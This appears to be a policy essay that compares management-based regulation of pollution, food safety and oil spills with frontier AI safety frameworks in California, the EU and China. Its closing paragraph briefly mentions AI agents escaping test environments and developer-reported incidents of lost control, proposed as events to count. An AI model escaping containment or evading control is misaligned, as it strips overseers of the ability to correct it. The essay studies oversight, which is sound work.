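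A cap works only if the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost, and an equipment rule works best if the plants are alike and their technology is stable. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning duties suit problems that meet neither condition, such as chemical accidents. A plant that has never had an explosion may still be dangerous, and the federal rule on chemical safety covered more than 25,000 very different facilities.

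### Does frontier AI fit the description?

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, prefer to regulate AI with a "leash", which gives the developer room to move but requires its managers and engineers to keep watching the system. They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which keep traffic on a known road. A model can get around a fixed rule, such as a ban on using race as a variable, by learning to discriminate from zip codes. They accept performance tests for narrow products such as AI-assisted brakes, but think such tests fit general-purpose models badly because people use these models for so many things.

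That argument is about all uses of AI, whereas frontier safety frameworks deal with a few dangerous abilities in models that a small number of developers build in similar ways. Differences between firms are therefore a weak reason to let each developer choose its own thresholds. The speed of change is a better reason, because a test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may be useless next year. Severe harm is also hard to measure before it happens.

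### When will a firm follow its own plan?

Coglianese and Lazer model the firm's decision in two steps. The firm first decides whether to plan, and learns only afterwards what carrying out the plan would cost or save. If M is its net gain from carrying out the plan and P is the penalty it expects for shelving it, the firm carries out the plan when

M > −P.

If a developer's framework requires it to delay a model, and the delay would cost $50 million in sales, M is −$50 million. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, so the fine alone would not give the developer enough reason to wait, even if the attorney general were certain to find out. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover could be enough. Bad publicity and other lawsuits also add to P.

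Enforcing only the second step can backfire. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that it discovers a hazard whose repair would benefit only the public, and that the regulator would make it spend $2 million on the repair. The expected value becomes

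0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000,

and the firm prefers not to look. The law therefore usually has to require both the analysis and the follow-through. SB 53 requires both, but a developer chooses its own tests and can still avoid the ones most likely to give an expensive answer.

Planning alone can change a firm's conduct when the plan also saves it money, as when a factory buys less solvent because it wastes less. Massachusetts required large users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but didn't require them to carry out the plans or publish them. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

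A few AI safeguards also serve the company's own interests. Protecting model weights, for example, protects its most valuable property, at least until it publishes them. Withholding a finished model is purely a loss for the company, so companies are least likely to keep that promise without enforcement.

### What the pollution laws achieved

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) provides the best statistical evidence. Fourteen US states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. The study followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared those under these laws with those elsewhere. The total pounds of toxic chemicals released fell more at plants under the laws. These plants were also more likely to adopt source reduction, which means changing the process so that it creates less pollution.

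The comparison accounts for national trends, such as cleaner technology that every state was adopting, but it can't fully remove a problem with the data. Plants report their own releases to a federal inventory, and they have to report a chemical only above a certain threshold. If a plant falls just below that threshold, its reported releases disappear, even though most of the pollution may remain. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project behind Bennear's study, estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts. Comparing states corrects for this only if plants elsewhere dropped below the threshold at about the same rate.

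Massachusetts credited its law with at least part of an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s. Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without comparable laws also did better than the national average, so the fall is weak evidence of the effect of planning.

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) followed nearly 6,500 plants for 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programs cut average releases by 11% to 15%. Most of these programs offered technical help, training, grants or awards, so the study isn't a direct test of compulsory plans. Some states also charged filing fees and penalized plants that failed to report, but these measures changed releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

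That last result is discouraging for AI, where the most dangerous abilities are among the hardest things to monitor. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash concluded from the environmental research that such strategies could improve firms' conduct, but not by enough, or reliably enough, to be society's main approach to protecting the environment.

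### Plans that left out the hazards

Food safety shows how bad mandatory safety plans can be. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a food processor has to list what could contaminate its products and find the points in production where it can prevent this. It has to set a limit for each point and keep records showing that it stayed within the limits. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) made meat and poultry plants adopt HACCP in the late 1990s.

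In 2000 and 2001 the department reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations at 44. At 42 of these, the hazard analysis was incomplete, so the plant had a plan but had not properly done the work the plan was supposed to be based on. The reviewed plants were slightly less than 1% of the total and may not have been typical.

USDA inspectors were in these plants continuously. They could see whether a plant followed its plan, but they generally lacked the expertise to judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they could need up to five more years to review every plan. Fish processors, which come under a different agency, had one inspection a year. In about half of those inspections the production line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors' plans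 still didn't comply with it.

Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group. The USDA had also set its own limits for Salmonella and E. coli and tested samples against them, so the improvement can't all be credited to the plans. There is no measure comparable to a Salmonella count for loss of control of AI systems.

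Oil companies' spill-response plans for the Gulf of Mexico were closer to a pure formality. BP's plan, which a federal agency had approved before the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, discussed protecting walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, and listed a wildlife expert who had died in 2005. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, Representative Edward Markey said that five oil companies' plans were 90% identical.

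### Why policies drift away from the work

Sociologists call the gap between an organization's formal policies and its daily work "decoupling". The idea comes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). In their account, organizations adopt the structures outsiders expect of a responsible organization because doing so brings legitimacy and resources. These structures often get in the way of the work, so organizations keep the two separate. They avoid close inspection, and people inside and outside assume that everyone is acting in good faith. This can happen without anyone lying, as when a safety team writes a sincere policy that the people who schedule releases rarely open.

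Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell's *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) explains why the structures look alike. Organizations become alike because the law or a powerful partner demands it, because they imitate whoever seems successful when they are uncertain, or because their professional staff share training and networks. AI developers face all three pressures. California and the EU ask for similar documents, METR offers a sample framework that anyone can copy, and the same experts have advised several governments and companies. One would expect these pressures to produce similar frameworks, whether or not the companies make similar decisions.

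Copying can still spread good practice. Bui and Kapon found that pollution programs had larger effects when information about them passed between plants, mainly within an industry rather than between neighboring states. An AI developer may become safer by copying a rival's method of testing for deception, but not by copying the rival's chapter headings.

*Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) gives direct evidence of decoupling among companies in China that held ISO certificates for their management systems. How fully a company complied depended on its own capabilities, what its customers wanted, how closely they monitored it, and whether it expected them to punish failures, so companies with the same certificate could behave quite differently. The study also suggests that large customers who care about severe risks could put pressure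 on Chinese AI developers even where the state does not.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities that had committed to policing themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

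Regular inspection thus seems to make firms more likely to keep voluntary promises. Promises made under threat, however, may be mainly attempts to end the threat. The study is observational, so facilities that attracted more inspectors may have differed in other ways too.

### Which conditions hold in the three places?

Together, the studies suggest that plans are most likely to change conduct when firms have to carry them out, someone competent judges their content, and regulators check results for themselves.

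| Condition | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm must carry out its plan | Yes, whatever the plan contains | Partly; the Code is voluntary, but the duty to reduce systemic risk is binding | No; a company need not have a plan |
| Someone competent judges the content | No official has to | The AI Office can, with a small staff | No required company plans to judge |
| Regulators check results themselves | No routine testing | They can test models, but no such test is publicly known | Before launch, but for content rather than catastrophic abilities |

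The EU comes closest on paper. It resembles the USDA around 2000, which had broad access to firms but too few people who could assess their plans.

### How far does the comparison carry?

Tens of thousands of plants came under the chemical safety rules, whereas a few dozen developers at most build frontier models. The smaller number should make supervision easier. Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance and the United States doesn't, apparently because the American agency lacks the resources. A government could employ enough specialists to read every frontier framework closely. But the small number also rules out a study like Bennear's, which needed thousands of plants outside the planning laws for comparison. The largest developers sell almost everywhere, so there is hardly any unregulated group to compare them with.

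AI also changes much faster than meat processing. If a regulator took five years to review a framework, the models it covered would be long obsolete. Even a yearly review may be slow, because Anthropic issued at least two versions of its policy in the first seven months of 2026.

A harder problem is that the worst harms are rare. Suppose ten developers each had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of ten years without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If good planning halved each developer's risk, the chance would rise to 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the plans had worked, and a single failure could outweigh all the benefits of the earlier caution.

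The evidence on chemical accidents has the same problem on a smaller scale. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the first of the federal planning rules dates from 1992, so some of the fall may have come before it.

Researchers could instead count events that happen more often, such as thefts of weights, agents escaping from a test environment, and outside testers breaking safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control, which suggests there would be enough to count. Companies would have to report them under the same definitions each year. Otherwise the reporting rules could account for part of any fall in the numbers, as they may have in Massachusetts.
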